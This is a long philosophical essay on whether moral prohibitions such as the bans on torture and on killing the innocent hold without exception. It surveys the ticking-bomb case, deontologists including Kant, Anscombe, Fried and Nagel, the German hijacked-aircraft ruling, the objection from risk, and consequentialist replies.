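# Absolute Prohibitions, Case-by-Case Weighing, and Whether Exceptions Erode a Rule

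## What an absolute prohibition is and what it is contrasted with

An absolute prohibition is a rule that forbids a kind of act in all circumstances, whatever the consequences. Philosophers, lawyers and religious authorities have defended such rules against torture and against killing the innocent, among other acts. Their opponents think any rule should have exceptions when breaking it would clearly do more good than harm. Much of the debate concerns one imagined case that philosophers call the ticking bomb.

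The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Torture* gives a version of the ticking-bomb case in which a terrorist group has hidden a small nuclear device in London that is about to go off. The police have captured a man who refuses to talk. Intercepted calls and e-mails show that the attack is under way and that he leads the group. The police's other sources have dried up, and there is no time to evacuate the city. If they torture him, there is a reasonable chance that he will reveal where the device is; if they do not, thousands of people will die. Torture is unlawful there, and the police do not normally use it. May they torture him? The case isolates the question of whether the rule against torture should hold when almost everything else favours breaking it, though critics doubt that real emergencies ever look like this.

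People divide fairly evenly over whether torture is ever acceptable. Just before the 2016 presidential election, Pew Research Center surveyed 4,265 American adults for *Americans divided in views of use of torture in U.S. anti-terror efforts*, and 48% said that some circumstances make torture acceptable in anti-terror efforts, while 49% said that none do. In Pew's spring 2015 survey of 38 countries, a median of 45% thought their government could not justify torturing suspected terrorists for information about attacks, and 40% thought it could. In 2016 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked about torturing captured enemy combatants for military information. Of those who answered, 48% called it wrong, 36% would allow it and 16% did not know. In a 1999 survey, 66% had called it wrong.

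Answers also change with how the case is described. In Hassner's *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture* (2022), 1,031 American adults read about a suspect who knows something about a coming attack and is more likely to cooperate if his interrogators deny him sleep. About 76% of those who read only this approved, compared with 60% of those who also read that the interrogation might last a month. Hassner chose sleep deprivation because respondents in earlier surveys had objected to it least. Some people may not consider a night or two of it torture. A poll on "torture" therefore partly measures what respondents picture when they hear the word.

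### The main terms

A constraint is a moral limit on what one may do to others in pursuit of good results. In *Deontological ethics*, McNaughton and Rawling (2011) list lying, killing innocent people and torture among the acts that constraints typically forbid, and note that obeying a constraint may mean passing up the best outcome. Some constraints are absolute. Their example is the traditional Roman Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. Other constraints have a threshold, a level of threatened harm beyond which they no longer apply. If the threshold for torture lies between two lives and a thousand, an officer may not torture someone to save two people but may do so to save a thousand.

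Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. Some deontologists think these constraints are absolute, and others think they give way once the stakes pass a threshold. In consequentialist theories, the rightness of acts, or of rules, depends only on their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates the difference with a case called Transplant. Five of a surgeon's patients will die unless they get new organs, and a healthy sixth patient has organs that could save all five. A consequentialist who judges each act directly must tell the surgeon to kill the healthy patient if the killing has no further effects that matter. A deontologist can tell the surgeon that the killing is wrong, even though four more people would survive.

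Consequentialists cannot entirely close this gap by counting violated rights among the bad results. Suppose an officer could stop two acts of torture by other people, but only by torturing someone himself. If the aim is to have as little torture as possible, he should go ahead. On the most familiar kind of deontology he must still refuse, because the norm governs his own actions rather than the total amount of torture.

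Cost-benefit reasoning is a method of deciding each case by comparing the expected good and bad results of the available options. A transport ministry uses it when it chooses between two crash barriers by comparing the lives each would save with its price, and people can approve of this without being consequentialists. A consequentialist also doesn't have to recommend the method everywhere. She might think that frightened officers holding a suspect would get better results by not calculating, because they calculate so badly.

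The word "absolute" can confuse because it has two meanings. As *Moral Absolutes* explains, philosophers today mostly use "moral absolute" for a prohibition that holds without exception, and less often for a standard that applies to everyone, including people in societies that do not accept it. A prohibition can be absolute in one sense but not the other. Someone may believe that the ban on torture applies to every government but lapses when a city is at stake. A monastic order may forbid its members to own property, without exception, and not suppose that the rule applies to anyone outside the order. The dispute over the ticking bomb concerns only the first meaning. The best-known defenders of absolutes in that sense are Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, and Elizabeth Anscombe, the twentieth-century British one. Whether the ban on deliberately killing the innocent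 is absolute also bears directly on euthanasia, abortion and the protection of civilians in war.

### What does not count as an exception

An exception to a rule is a class of cases in which an act the rule otherwise forbids is permissible. "Never torture, except to find a hidden nuclear device" contains one. People often mistake other things for exceptions, and an absolutist can accept all of those without abandoning absolutism.

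Killing in self-defence is the most common example of an act that falls outside a prohibition and so needs no exception. A woman who kills an attacker to save her own life does not commit murder, because the definition of murder doesn't cover what she did. Absolutists need this distinction. Few people will accept a ban on all killing, since it would rule out self-defence, so absolutists usually defend a narrower ban on intentionally killing the innocent. Definitions of torture raise the same issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who bites her rapist's face until the pain makes him stop. She intentionally inflicts extreme suffering on a man who has not consented and has no defence against it, which is enough to meet a simple definition of torture, yet it would be absurd to call her a torturer. The entry therefore adds that torture must also substantially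 curtail the victim's autonomy, and that in general the torturer aims to break the victim's will. Under this definition her act is not torture, so a ban on torture needs no exception for it.

This move is open to abuse. Some deontologists think that every true moral norm has many qualifications, so that "do not murder innocents" is short for a longer rule with a list of exceptions. Many other deontologists find this ad hoc, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because the theorist seems to write the list after the fact. A theorist could write any exception into the definition this way, and the rule would then be absolute in name only. A rough test is whether the qualification describes the act, as "the person killed was attacking her" does, or the stakes, as "thousands would otherwise die" does. A rule with a qualification about the stakes depends on the consequences, so it is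 not absolute.

Someone who offers an excuse after the act concedes that the rule forbade what she did but argues that she does not deserve the usual blame or punishment. Suppose the London police torture the man and find the bomb. They have still committed a serious crime and can expect a trial, at which the court may weigh mitigating circumstances. They may also plead necessity, arguing that breaking the law was the only way to avert a greater evil. Lawyers treat necessity sometimes as an excuse and sometimes as a full justification. If courts accept it as a justification, and interrogators know this beforehand, the law has an exception even if the statute does not mention one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions about necessity for roughly this reason. "Greater evil" is a vague standard, and judges interpreting it may favour the security services over the people being interrogated.

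Moral philosophers separate the wrongness of an act from the blame deserved by the person who did it in much the same way. One could even hold that an officer who tortures an innocent person to save a thousand others acts wrongly and also deserves praise for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that combination odd, and it gives the officer little help in deciding what to do.

A pardon comes later still, after the verdict. The usual illustration is a case in which sailors adrift without food killed and ate their cabin boy. The court convicted them of murder, and the authorities then commuted the sentence. The commutation did not create an exception for starving sailors in the law of murder. The next crew in that position would face the same charge and could only hope for the same mercy. This uncertainty is a large part of the difference between clemency and permission. If everyone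 could count on clemency, the practical difference would be much smaller.

Overriding a duty for something weightier differs from writing an exception into the rule, and it does count against absolutism. The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that most of our duties are "prima facie", meaning that each has force but another consideration may override it on a given occasion. On one reading of Ross, an overridden duty still has some effect, such as an obligation to apologise to the person wronged or compensate them, whereas an exception written into the rule would have no such effect. The police may go ahead on either account, so the difference matters little to the man in the cell.

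### Three separate questions

The ticking-bomb case raises three questions, and people who agree on one often disagree on another. The first is whether it would be wrong for these officers to torture this man. The second is how an officer in that position should reason about what to do. The third is what public rule a parliament should enact or a police force should put in its manual.

Anscombe took the most severe view of deliberation, holding that a person of good character does not even consider an absolutely prohibited act, whatever disaster might follow from refusing. People can adopt a similar practice without holding so severe a view. A non-negotiable rule is one that the people bound by it refuse to trade against benefits, whether or not they think it absolute in principle. A recovering alcoholic may grant that one glass of wine at her daughter's wedding would probably do no harm,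 and still refuse to reopen the question every time someone offers her a drink.

A public rule raises considerations that a single act does not. Laws deal with recurring situations and large numbers of people, so they have to ignore differences that might matter morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls law a blunt instrument and morality a sharp one, and gives the example of a skilled driver in a superior car who goes ten kilometres an hour over the limit on an empty road in perfect conditions. He may be safer than most people driving within the limit, but he still gets the fine, and few would want to rewrite the traffic code for him. The entry makes a similar point about a soldier who deserts because his wife has fallen dangerously ill. He may be doing the right thing, but it does not follow that the law against desertion should make an exception for soldiers with sick wives.

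Several philosophers apply the same reasoning to torture. Tibor Machan proposed in 1990 that torture may be morally justified in some extreme emergency but that the law should never permit it, and Seumas Miller and Jeff McMahan later developed this position. Someone who holds it can accept that the London police may torture the bomber in those exact circumstances, yet still expect the officers to stand trial and oppose any law permitting torture in such emergencies. This is consistent because judging a single act is different from setting a standing rule for every police officer in the country. The American lawyer Alan Dershowitz agrees that torture is justified in some emergencies, but he concludes that judges should therefore be able to issue warrants for it.

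This makes the polls harder to interpret. Pew asked Americans whether any circumstances make it acceptable for their country to use torture. A reader of Miller could honestly answer either way, depending on whether she took the question to be about a single desperate act or about government policy. Some of the 49% who said "never" may think torture would be right in the London case but not want any government to have the power to use it.

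Many people who want the public rule against torture to have no exceptions worry mainly about what an exception would lead to. They argue that once the law lets officials torture to save a city from a nuclear bomb, officials will come to torture over smaller bombs and on weaker suspicions. They call this a slippery slope, a process in which accepting one step makes it materially more likely that others will later take a worse one.

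## The view that some acts must never be done

An absolutist can object to an act without predicting a slippery slope. The American legal scholar Charles Fried, in *Heaven*, argues that torture is wrong even when it averts a disaster and has no other bad effects. Most opponents of torture rely at some point on its effects. Fried's example is Henry Shue, who conceded in 1978 that torture for information might in theory be justifiable, but thought real cases almost never meet the conditions. Interrogators can't be sure they have the right man, that he will tell the truth, or that the practice won't spread. But anyone can invent a case that meets all the conditions, and an absolutist would refuse to torture even then.

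### From Kant to Nagel

The most notorious example comes from a 1797 essay by Immanuel Kant, in which a murderer comes to the door and asks whether the householder's friend, his intended victim, is inside. Kant concluded that the householder may not lie even then. He thought that if she says her friend has gone out, and the friend has in fact slipped out and runs into the murderer, she shares responsibility for the death, but that if she tells the truth, she is not responsible for what the murderer does. Few philosophers accept this, and an absolutist about torture doesn't have to, since a person can think torture is always wrong without thinking the same of lying. Later absolutists have drawn more on Kant's principle that one must respect the humanity in every person and never treat anyone merely as a means.

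Elizabeth Anscombe defended absolute prohibitions in "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), the paper that gave consequentialism its name. She complained that every well-known English moral philosopher of her day left it open whether one might kill an innocent person as a means to something else. What she called the Hebrew-Christian ethic had ruled out "choosing to kill the innocent for any purpose, however good". On that view, describing an act as choosing to kill the innocent is enough to rule it out, whatever the consequences. In 1956 she had opposed Oxford's plan to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She thought that killing civilians to make their government surrender was murder, even if it shortened the war.

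Anscombe thought that the idea of moral obligation had made sense as part of a belief in divine law, and that a secular philosopher could not simply take over the old prohibitions without that belief. She compared keeping the idea without the belief to still calling people criminals after abolishing and forgetting the criminal courts. She advised secular philosophers to replace "morally wrong" with plainer words such as "unjust", and she thought that having an innocent man executed was as clear a case of injustice as there could be.

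Her husband, Peter Geach, relied on God directly. In *God and the Soul* (1969) he asked what happens if a person can obey one divine law only by breaking another. He granted that such a situation is logically possible, but he thought God's providence could ensure that nobody ends up in it without being at fault. Only believers can use this answer. Fried wants to do without it. His title refers to the temptation to suppose that the people who die because an official refused to torture will find solace in heaven. He thinks this spoils the problem, because it makes the refusal right only because everything turns out well in the end.

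John Finnis, a Catholic legal philosopher from Australia, has tried to state absolutes without relying on theology. "Murder is always wrong" is trivial if "murder" just means wrongful killing. As a writer in Public Discourse explains, Finnis therefore requires an exceptionless norm to describe the act without words that already condemn it, as "intentionally killing an innocent person" arguably does. He allows no exceptions because he thinks basic goods such as life, knowledge and friendship have no common scale, so the claim that a killing would do more good overall has no definite sense. This argument is least convincing when the goods on both sides are of the same kind. A lifeguard who can reach either one swimmer or five can see which outcome is worse. Finnis can accept that and still deny that the lifeguard may drown the one to save the five, but he then needs another basis for the ban.

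Thomas Nagel's "War and Massacre" (1972), written during the Vietnam War, has no religious premises. Nagel thought that absolutism governs how one person may treat another, and that even hostile treatment must be aimed at the person because of something that person is doing. If a taxi driver overcharges you, you may argue about the fare, but you may not mock his accent or let down his tyres. Similarly, a soldier may shoot at the man who is shooting at him, but may not bomb the man's children to demoralise him. But Nagel also thought that when the benefits of breaking an absolute restriction are overwhelming and nearly certain, it may become impossible to keep to it, and that a person in that position may have no innocent course left.

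### The agent's conduct and the victim's claim

Absolutists give two explanations of why some acts must never be done, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls agent-centred and patient-centred. On the agent-centred account, each of us is responsible above all for what we ourselves do, and a torturer has himself done evil. On the patient-centred account, the prohibition comes from a right held by the victim (the "patient"), usually a right not to be used for other people's benefit without consent.

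The agent-centred account easily explains why an officer may not torture one man to stop two other torturers, a verdict that critics call the paradox of deontology. The officer would be committing this crime himself, whereas the others would be committed by other people. But to many people this looks self-absorbed, because the officer avoids doing wrong while the world around him gets much worse. Fried answers that without a sharp line between what we do and what we fail to prevent, the duty to prevent evil would take over our lives. If each of us had to minimise all the torture and killing in the world, nobody could justify an evening with friends. This is a good reason to limit the duty to prevent evil, but a weaker reason for an absolute ban, because someone could limit the everyday duty in this way and still think that an officer may torture once to save a city.

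The patient-centred account avoids the charge of self-absorption and fits some familiar judgments. In Transplant, the surgeon uses the healthy patient because he needs the patient's organs. Philosophers contrast this with Trolley, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a bystander diverts it onto a siding, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may divert it. He uses nobody, since the five would be just as safe if the siding were empty. He still uses nobody if he pulls the lever because he hates the man on the siding, although an agent-centred theorist who focuses on intentions condemns him.

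The patient-centred account is also stricter in some places. Suppose that a squad of soldiers will all die unless they throw one of their number onto the enemy's barbed wire and climb over him. Some agent-centred theorists allow this, because the others only hasten the death of a man who was about to die anyway. A right against being used rules it out. But a man who kills his neighbour out of spite doesn't use him for anything, so that right can't explain why the killing is wrong. Defenders of the patient-centred account have to say that ordinary murder is wrong because of its bad results, which seems backwards to anyone who thought that killing the innocent was the central case.

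Fried draws on both explanations. Moshe Halbertal, an Israeli philosopher, objects that a torture victim is at least alive at the end, and that most people would rather suffer torture than death. Fried replies that a soldier who kills in battle is trying to overcome an opponent's resistance, whereas a torturer tries to cause a person so much pain that he can no longer choose anything. This plausibly explains why torture is a special kind of wrong, but it doesn't settle whether torture could ever be the lesser wrong.

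### How absolute duties avoid conflict

A person must always be able to obey every absolute duty. If two of them conflicted, she would do something absolutely wrong whatever she chose. Kant declared such a conflict inconceivable, but absolutists have to define their duties so that none can occur. An absolute duty to save every life in danger would sometimes be impossible to obey, because a lifeguard cannot be in two bays at once. Prohibitions are easier to reconcile, since a person can usually obey all of them by refraining from every prohibited act. Even so, a ban on every act that leads to an innocent death would rule out much of surgery, since some patients die of their operations. Absolutists therefore narrow the bans with two old doctrines from Catholic moral theology.

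Under the doctrine of double effect, one may never intend an evil such as the death of an innocent person, either as an end or as a means. A great enough good can, however, justify harm that one foresees only as a side effect. The usual illustration compares two pilots. One bombs a city to terrify its government into surrendering, and his plan works only if people die. The other bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill families who live nearby, though he would be relieved to learn that they had left. Only the terror bomber breaks the absolute rule, even if both pilots kill the same number of people.

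An article in Public Discourse argues that double effect makes sense only to someone who already accepts a norm without exceptions, because anyone else could break the norm whenever the benefits were large and would not need the doctrine. This goes a little too far, since someone might use the doctrine because they think intended harm is much harder to justify than foreseen harm, but not impossible to justify.

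A more damaging complaint is that people can describe their intentions to suit themselves. The legal scholar Leo Katz calls such manoeuvres "avoision". In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Michael Huemer (2010) imagines the terror bomber admitting that he intended to kill his victims but denying that he intended to kill anyone innocent, since his plan would have worked equally well if everyone in the city had been an enemy soldier. This defence is obviously bad, but to reject it the absolutist has to say that it is wrong to intentionally kill people whom one has good reason to believe innocent. The rule then depends on the bomber's evidence, and the objection from risk starts from that point.

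The doctrine of doing and allowing concerns what a person causes. In the broad form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, it places several things outside the absolute ban on killing, although bad enough consequences can still make them wrong:

- failing to save someone, as opposed to killing him
- withdrawing a protection that one had provided oneself, as when doctors disconnect a patient from a machine they had connected him to
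- helping someone else to kill, as when a man drives terrorists to a policeman because they will otherwise murder his family
- redirecting an existing threat from many people to fewer
- hastening a death that is about to happen anyway

The bystander in Trolley now faces no conflict. If he leaves the lever alone, he fails to save five people, and if he pulls it, he redirects a threat towards one. Neither choice breaks the absolute rule, so he may consider how many people would die in each case. The distinctions are hard to do without. If failing to save someone counted as killing, the rule would forbid throwing a rope to two drowning people when a third needed it too.

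Critics object that someone who watches a baby drown in a puddle is as much to blame as someone who holds its head under. An absolutist can agree, because he needs to claim only that nobody may weigh the killing against benefits, while a rescuer may have to choose whom to save. The number of exemptions is a bigger worry. The man who drives the terrorists to their victim has done something very like what the rule forbids, and each further exemption makes the ban easier to obey by making it cover less. Some conflicts also remain despite the exemptions. On Huemer's reading, Kant held that one must always keep one's promises, but anyone can make two promises that turn out to be incompatible.

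### The German ruling on hijacked aircraft

On 15 February 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision of the Aviation Security Act, which had been in force since January 2005. The provision allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop the attack. The court held that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons for this purpose, and that the provision violated the right to life together with Article 1, which declares human dignity inviolable. The judges reasoned that a state which shoots down innocent passengers and crew treats them as mere objects in an operation to rescue other people.

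The court held that it made no difference that the passengers would probably die within minutes anyway, because the constitution protects a life however little of it remains. It also rejected the claims that the passengers had agreed to die by buying a ticket or had become part of the weapon by sitting inside it. The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but it may use only means that the constitution allows. The court saw no violation of dignity if everyone on board was an attacker, since attackers are responsible for the attack and can call it off.

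In one respect the judges went further than most absolutist philosophers need to. They applied Kant's language about objects to shooting down the plane, which the usual Kantian test, whether the victim serves as a means, would arguably permit. The air force would not be using the passengers, because shooting down the plane would save the people on the ground equally well if the passenger seats were empty. A defender of double effect could add that the pilot foresees the passengers' deaths without intending them, and a defender of the distinction between doing and allowing could say that he only hastens them.

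The court expressly did not decide whether a minister or pilot who shot down the plane anyway would deserve punishment, and it left open whether citizens might have to give up their lives in an attack aimed at destroying the state itself. The prohibition is therefore absolute for a plane heading for a stadium, however full the stadium is, but the judgment does not settle whether it holds in the largest catastrophes.

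### Why modern law finds absolutes hard to ground

The German judges could point to a sentence in their constitution. Lawyers elsewhere often have less to rely on, and Jeremy Waldron's *Desanctification of Law and the Problem of Absolutes* (2022) tries to explain why. It starts from the sociologist Max Weber's view that a market economy needs calculable law. Lawyers therefore turned law into a technical system that people judge as a whole by how well it works, so no single rule in it is sacred. One of Waldron's examples is contract law. People used to speak of the sanctity of contracts, but under the doctrine of "efficient breach", a company can treat its promise as an option and pay damages instead if that is cheaper.

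Waldron finds the same change in criminal law and in the law of rights. A modern criminal code defines grades of homicide for officials to apply and sets a penalty for each, but it doesn't contain the words "Thou shalt not kill". American judges speak of constitutional rights as absolute but routinely balance them against one another and against the general interest.

Waldron thinks that morality has changed along with such law, which makes it harder to criticise the law from outside using older moral standards. Moral philosophers now commonly use a method called reflective equilibrium, in which they adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit. If a principle forbids lying to the murderer at the door, they amend the principle. People who think they may amend their principles will struggle to treat any of them as non-negotiable. The political philosopher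 John Rawls also argued that citizens should debate law in terms others can reasonably accept, which makes it uncivil to call torture a sin against the Holy Ghost. John Yoo, who had advised the Bush administration on interrogation, told Waldron in a 2005 debate that it would be very hard to be a Kantian and have any responsibility in government.

This history explains why absolutes sound odd to modern lawyers, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Waldron offers it as a diagnosis and still thinks morality needs some absolute prohibitions. He also describes the trend as uneven, and the German case supports this.

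### Catastrophe

In the German case there might be thousands of people on the ground, but opponents of absolutism prefer examples with larger numbers. If a million people will die unless an officer tortures one person, and an absolutist theory forbids the torture, many philosophers conclude that the theory is wrong.

One reply is to accept the result, as Kant did when he endorsed the saying "let justice be done though the world perish". In 1978 Fried wrote that it would seem fanatical to refuse to kill one innocent person when doing so would save a whole nation. He later withdrew this exception, partly because he could not see how to limit it. How certain must the disaster be, and how many people must be in danger? If an officer may torture the terrorist, but the terrorist can withstand the pain, may the officer torture the terrorist's small child instead?

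Fried also denies that calling torture categorically wrong means giving its wrongness an enormous weight. If it did, a large enough benefit would outweigh that wrongness, and one act of torture would be justifiable whenever it prevented several others. He compares the prohibition to a picture frame. People weigh good and bad results inside the frame, but they don't weigh the frame itself. He grants that a nation that tortures may well survive, but asks what it will survive as. An obvious objection is that Americans are still here after Truman dropped the bomb and the Bush administration used waterboarding. Fried answers that anyone who says this is demanding a bad consequence as proof that an act is wrong, and whether such proof is needed is the point in dispute.

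Fried is right that the absolutist is not contradicting himself. But the image of the frame describes the absolutist's position without giving an outsider much reason to adopt it, and Fried admits that his remark about survival is "not quite an argument". The worry about containing the exception counts against people who would allow torture only in a catastrophe, but not against someone who would weigh every case from the start.

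Anscombe responded to the catastrophe objection by refusing to discuss it. She wrote that anyone who thinks it an open question whether to have an innocent man executed "shows a corrupt mind". Her refusal is more than ordinary absolutism plus impatience, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it. A judge who had privately settled how large a bribe it would take for her to convict an innocent man would already be corrupt, even if nobody ever offered her the money. The refusal works less well for people whose job is to plan. Someone in the German government had to decide in advance what the air force would do about a hijacked plane, and declining to think about it would also have been a decision.

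Bernard Williams suggested that such situations lie beyond morality, and even beyond reason, so that people in them simply act. This doesn't help the absolutist much, because Williams expected that people would then do whatever they had to, including torturing an innocent person to prevent a nuclear holocaust. Other philosophers propose that morality still forbids the torture but that, all things considered, one should do it anyway. An absolutist who wants the officer to refrain is left with Kant's answer or Anscombe's, and the outcome for the city is the same under both.

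### The objection from risk

The cases so far assume that people know the relevant facts. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) asked what an absolute prohibition requires of someone who does not know whether it applies. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a woman with a rifle can stop him only by shooting him. Suppose that she may kill him if he is setting off the avalanche deliberately, but may never kill him if he is unaware of the danger and therefore innocent. She cannot be sure whether he knows of the danger.

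Huemer considers three rules she might follow. The first is to refuse to shoot if there is any chance at all that the skier is innocent. This rule follows from Piers Rawling's description, in *Deontology*, of an absolute constraint as a reason of infinite strength. A billionth of an infinite amount is still infinite, so a one-in-a-billion chance of killing an innocent person counts as heavily as a certainty. But almost everything people do carries some such chance, so the rule would forbid even driving to work.

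If she instead applies the prohibition only when she is certain that the skier is innocent, it will almost never apply, because people are almost never completely certain of anything.

The remaining option is a cut-off. Suppose she may shoot only when she is at least 95% sure that the shot will kill no innocent person. Two skiers on separate slopes are each threatening a different group of people. For each skier, she is 96% sure that he is not innocent, and the two cases are independent. Each shot meets the cut-off, but the chance that neither skier is innocent is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, which falls below it. She may therefore shoot each skier, whatever she does about the other, yet she may not shoot both.

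This violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The words "whatever she does" matter because one act can change the effect of another. For example, a bomb-disposal officer may be free to cut either the red wire or the blue wire, even though cutting both would set off the bomb. Shooting one skier, however, doesn't change what shooting the other will do.

A stricter cut-off has the same problem. If the standard is 99.9%, two shots at 99.92% each meet it separately, but the chance that neither kills an innocent person is about 99.84%, so together they fail. The risk grows with more shots, and after seventeen at 96% each, it is slightly more likely than not that at least one of the dead was innocent.

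Many absolutists would let her kill the skier even if he is innocent, since he is still a threat, so Huemer prefers an example from the courts. Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Any country that convicts thousands of people a year on less than perfect evidence can be practically certain that it punishes some innocent people. It seems an absolutist must either call for abolishing criminal punishment or explain why that knowledge doesn't count.

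### Which replies survive

A defender of double effect still has to specify how strong the evidence must be for the woman with the rifle, and faces the same three rules. Double effect may seem to avoid this problem, because people may know their own intentions even when they cannot know what will happen. Jackson and Smith doubted that anyone is certain even of their own intentions. Huemer's simpler answer is that the woman certainly intends to shoot this man but doesn't know whether he is innocent.

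Another reply is to apply the cut-off to the whole series of shots, so that after the first shot she may not take the second. This result is tolerable for two skiers, but the same rule is absurd for courts. Even if judges convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the permitted risk, they would almost certainly convict someone innocent over millions of trials, so the rule would require closing the courts. If the rule instead counted only each juror's own past verdicts, a juror who once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty this time, while a first-time juror on the same case would need 95%.

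Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed in 2008 that each potential victim's claim matters separately. Each skier can demand that nobody shoot him without strong enough evidence of his guilt, and the evidence against each is strong enough. The two skiers together are not a third person who can complain about the 92.16%. This deals with the arithmetic, and it also helps with criminal courts, where the risk to any one defendant can stay low.

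Huemer objects that a rule of this kind ignores how many people will die. He imagines a soldier in a just war who, under the rule, may not impose a risk of death above 10% on any innocent person. The soldier can use any of three tactics to end the war, and each would save far more lives than it takes.

| Tactic | Chance of killing innocent people | Innocent deaths if it happens | Verdict under the rule |
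|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant | 10.1% | 1 | Forbidden |
| Bomb a building whose occupants are either all innocent or all combatants | 10% | 500 | Permissible |
| Destroy one of ten cities, picked at random | 100% | 1,000,000 | Permissible |

If the soldier has to choose between the brother and the cities, under the rule he must destroy a city. Sergio Tenenbaum's *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017) adds the case of a man who wants to drive to a shop for running shoes and knows that driving will release a virus that is virtually certain to kill one person somewhere in the world. Nobody's individual risk is higher than about one in seven billion, but it would obviously be wrong for him to go. A cut-off for individual risk could handle these examples only with a further rule about total numbers, which would reintroduce the arithmetic.

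Tenenbaum replies that deontologists should not multiply probabilities at all. In his view, moral rules govern intentional acts, and what someone can do intentionally depends on what she knows. If she knows that the skier is attacking people deliberately, she may shoot. If she doesn't know this, the absolute ban applies, whatever the probability. Other rules cover risk. For example, a person may endanger a life only for a very significant good, but may impose trivial risks for small goods. Tenenbaum regards killing, endangering and imposing a trivial risk as different kinds of act, even though the boundaries between them are vague.

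Tenenbaum sees that a version of the problem returns. A soldier may know, each time he fires, that his target is a culpable aggressor, and also know that in a long enough war he will make a mistake. Tenenbaum answers that a series of acts can itself be an act of another kind. Suppose a man takes his dog to an office where he knows that one colleague is allergic, but not which one. She will react only if she and the dog get stuck in the lift together, so an occasional ride is harmless enough. Then he becomes the lift operator. Each ride is as safe as before, but bringing the dog every day now puts her at real risk, and he may not do it. Tenenbaum therefore accepts that every act in a series can be permissible when the whole series is not, which Huemer finds paradoxical.

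The dog case makes this reply believable, and it holds up best of the replies so far, but it has problems. Tenenbaum gives examples of when a series becomes a new kind of act, and some guidance about the different aims involved, but no general test. On his account, knowledge also depends on the stakes. In another of his cases, a man who charges children to pet his llama knows that it doesn't spit. When he learns that one child would be in agony for life if it did, he apparently no longer knows this. A critic will suspect that letting the stakes affect what he knows is a way of weighing them.

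Christian Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends a cut-off and tries to show that it isn't arbitrary. In his example, someone has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise has infinite value, and breaking one has infinite negative value. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. If *p* is the chance that he promised, painting has a chance *p* of being worth at least 20, and the game has a chance of 1 − *p*. Once *p* reaches 0.5, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and likelier to reach some, so he should paint. The cut-off therefore follows from the reasoning. It is also very lenient, since the same figure applied to shooting would permit firing at a skier who had a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney calls his answer to the problem of combined acts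 "intuitively imperfect".

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, compares the absolutist's problem to other puzzles about tiny probabilities, such as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet in return for a minute chance of an astronomical reward. One response to all of them is to ignore outcomes that are improbable enough. One difficulty Barrington raises is that which outcomes get ignored can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. A 6% chance of killing an innocent person is above a 5% limit, but someone who divides it into three ways it could happen, at 2% each, might ignore all three.

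Huemer would give up infinite weights. If certainly breaking a constraint counts against an act with some finite weight *W*, then a chance *p* of breaking it counts with weight *p* × *W*, and two small risks add up to a larger one. But a large enough benefit can then outweigh any constraint. An absolutist may prefer to fault the standard theory of choice under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that this theory may struggle to accommodate absolute constraints, and that a Kantian is not committed to it.

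The objection also threatens some prohibitions much more than others. A ban on killing or punishing the innocent is fully exposed to the objection, because a police marksman, a jury and a bomber pilot all act on evidence about who somebody is. An officer who waterboards a prisoner, however, knows what he is doing to him. If torture is wrong whoever the victim is, as Fried holds, the officer's doubts about the prisoner's guilt don't affect the ban. His uncertainty matters only when it is unclear whether an act counts as torture, as when he is 96% sure that one night without sleep doesn't and is considering a second.

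## The view that every case should be decided by weighing its consequences

People who weigh consequences have a simple answer to the puzzle of the two skiers. The woman with the rifle multiplies the value of each possible result of shooting by its probability, adds these up, and shoots if the total is higher than the total for holding fire. If each shot is worth taking and neither affects the other, both are worth taking together, so she needs no cut-off.

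This view rests on act consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it as the theory that an act is right if and only if its total good for everyone, minus its total bad, is greater than that of any other act open to the agent. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, counted only pleasure as good and only pain as bad. Later consequentialists have also counted knowledge, friendship, fairness and respect for rights as goods. A consequentialist may therefore think torture is bad for reasons beyond the pain it causes, but she cannot rule it out before comparing it with the alternatives.

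In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), J. J. C. Smart defends act utilitarianism by appealing to benevolence. Any rule that ignores results will sometimes require people to allow misery they could have prevented, and Smart thinks anyone who obeys it in those cases is open to a charge of heartlessness. He calls an act "right" if it has the best results and "rational" if it was likely to have them. If a man in 1938 saved a stranger from drowning and the stranger was Hitler, the rescue was wrong in Smart's sense, but Smart might still give the man a medal, because the desire to save lives usually does good.

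Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality* (1989) places the burden of proof on those who think morality forbids some ways of doing the most good. Nearly everyone agrees that if an act would do more good, that is a reason to do it, so defenders of these prohibitions must explain what defeats this reason. Kagan examines the usual explanations, including the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, and argues that none of them works.

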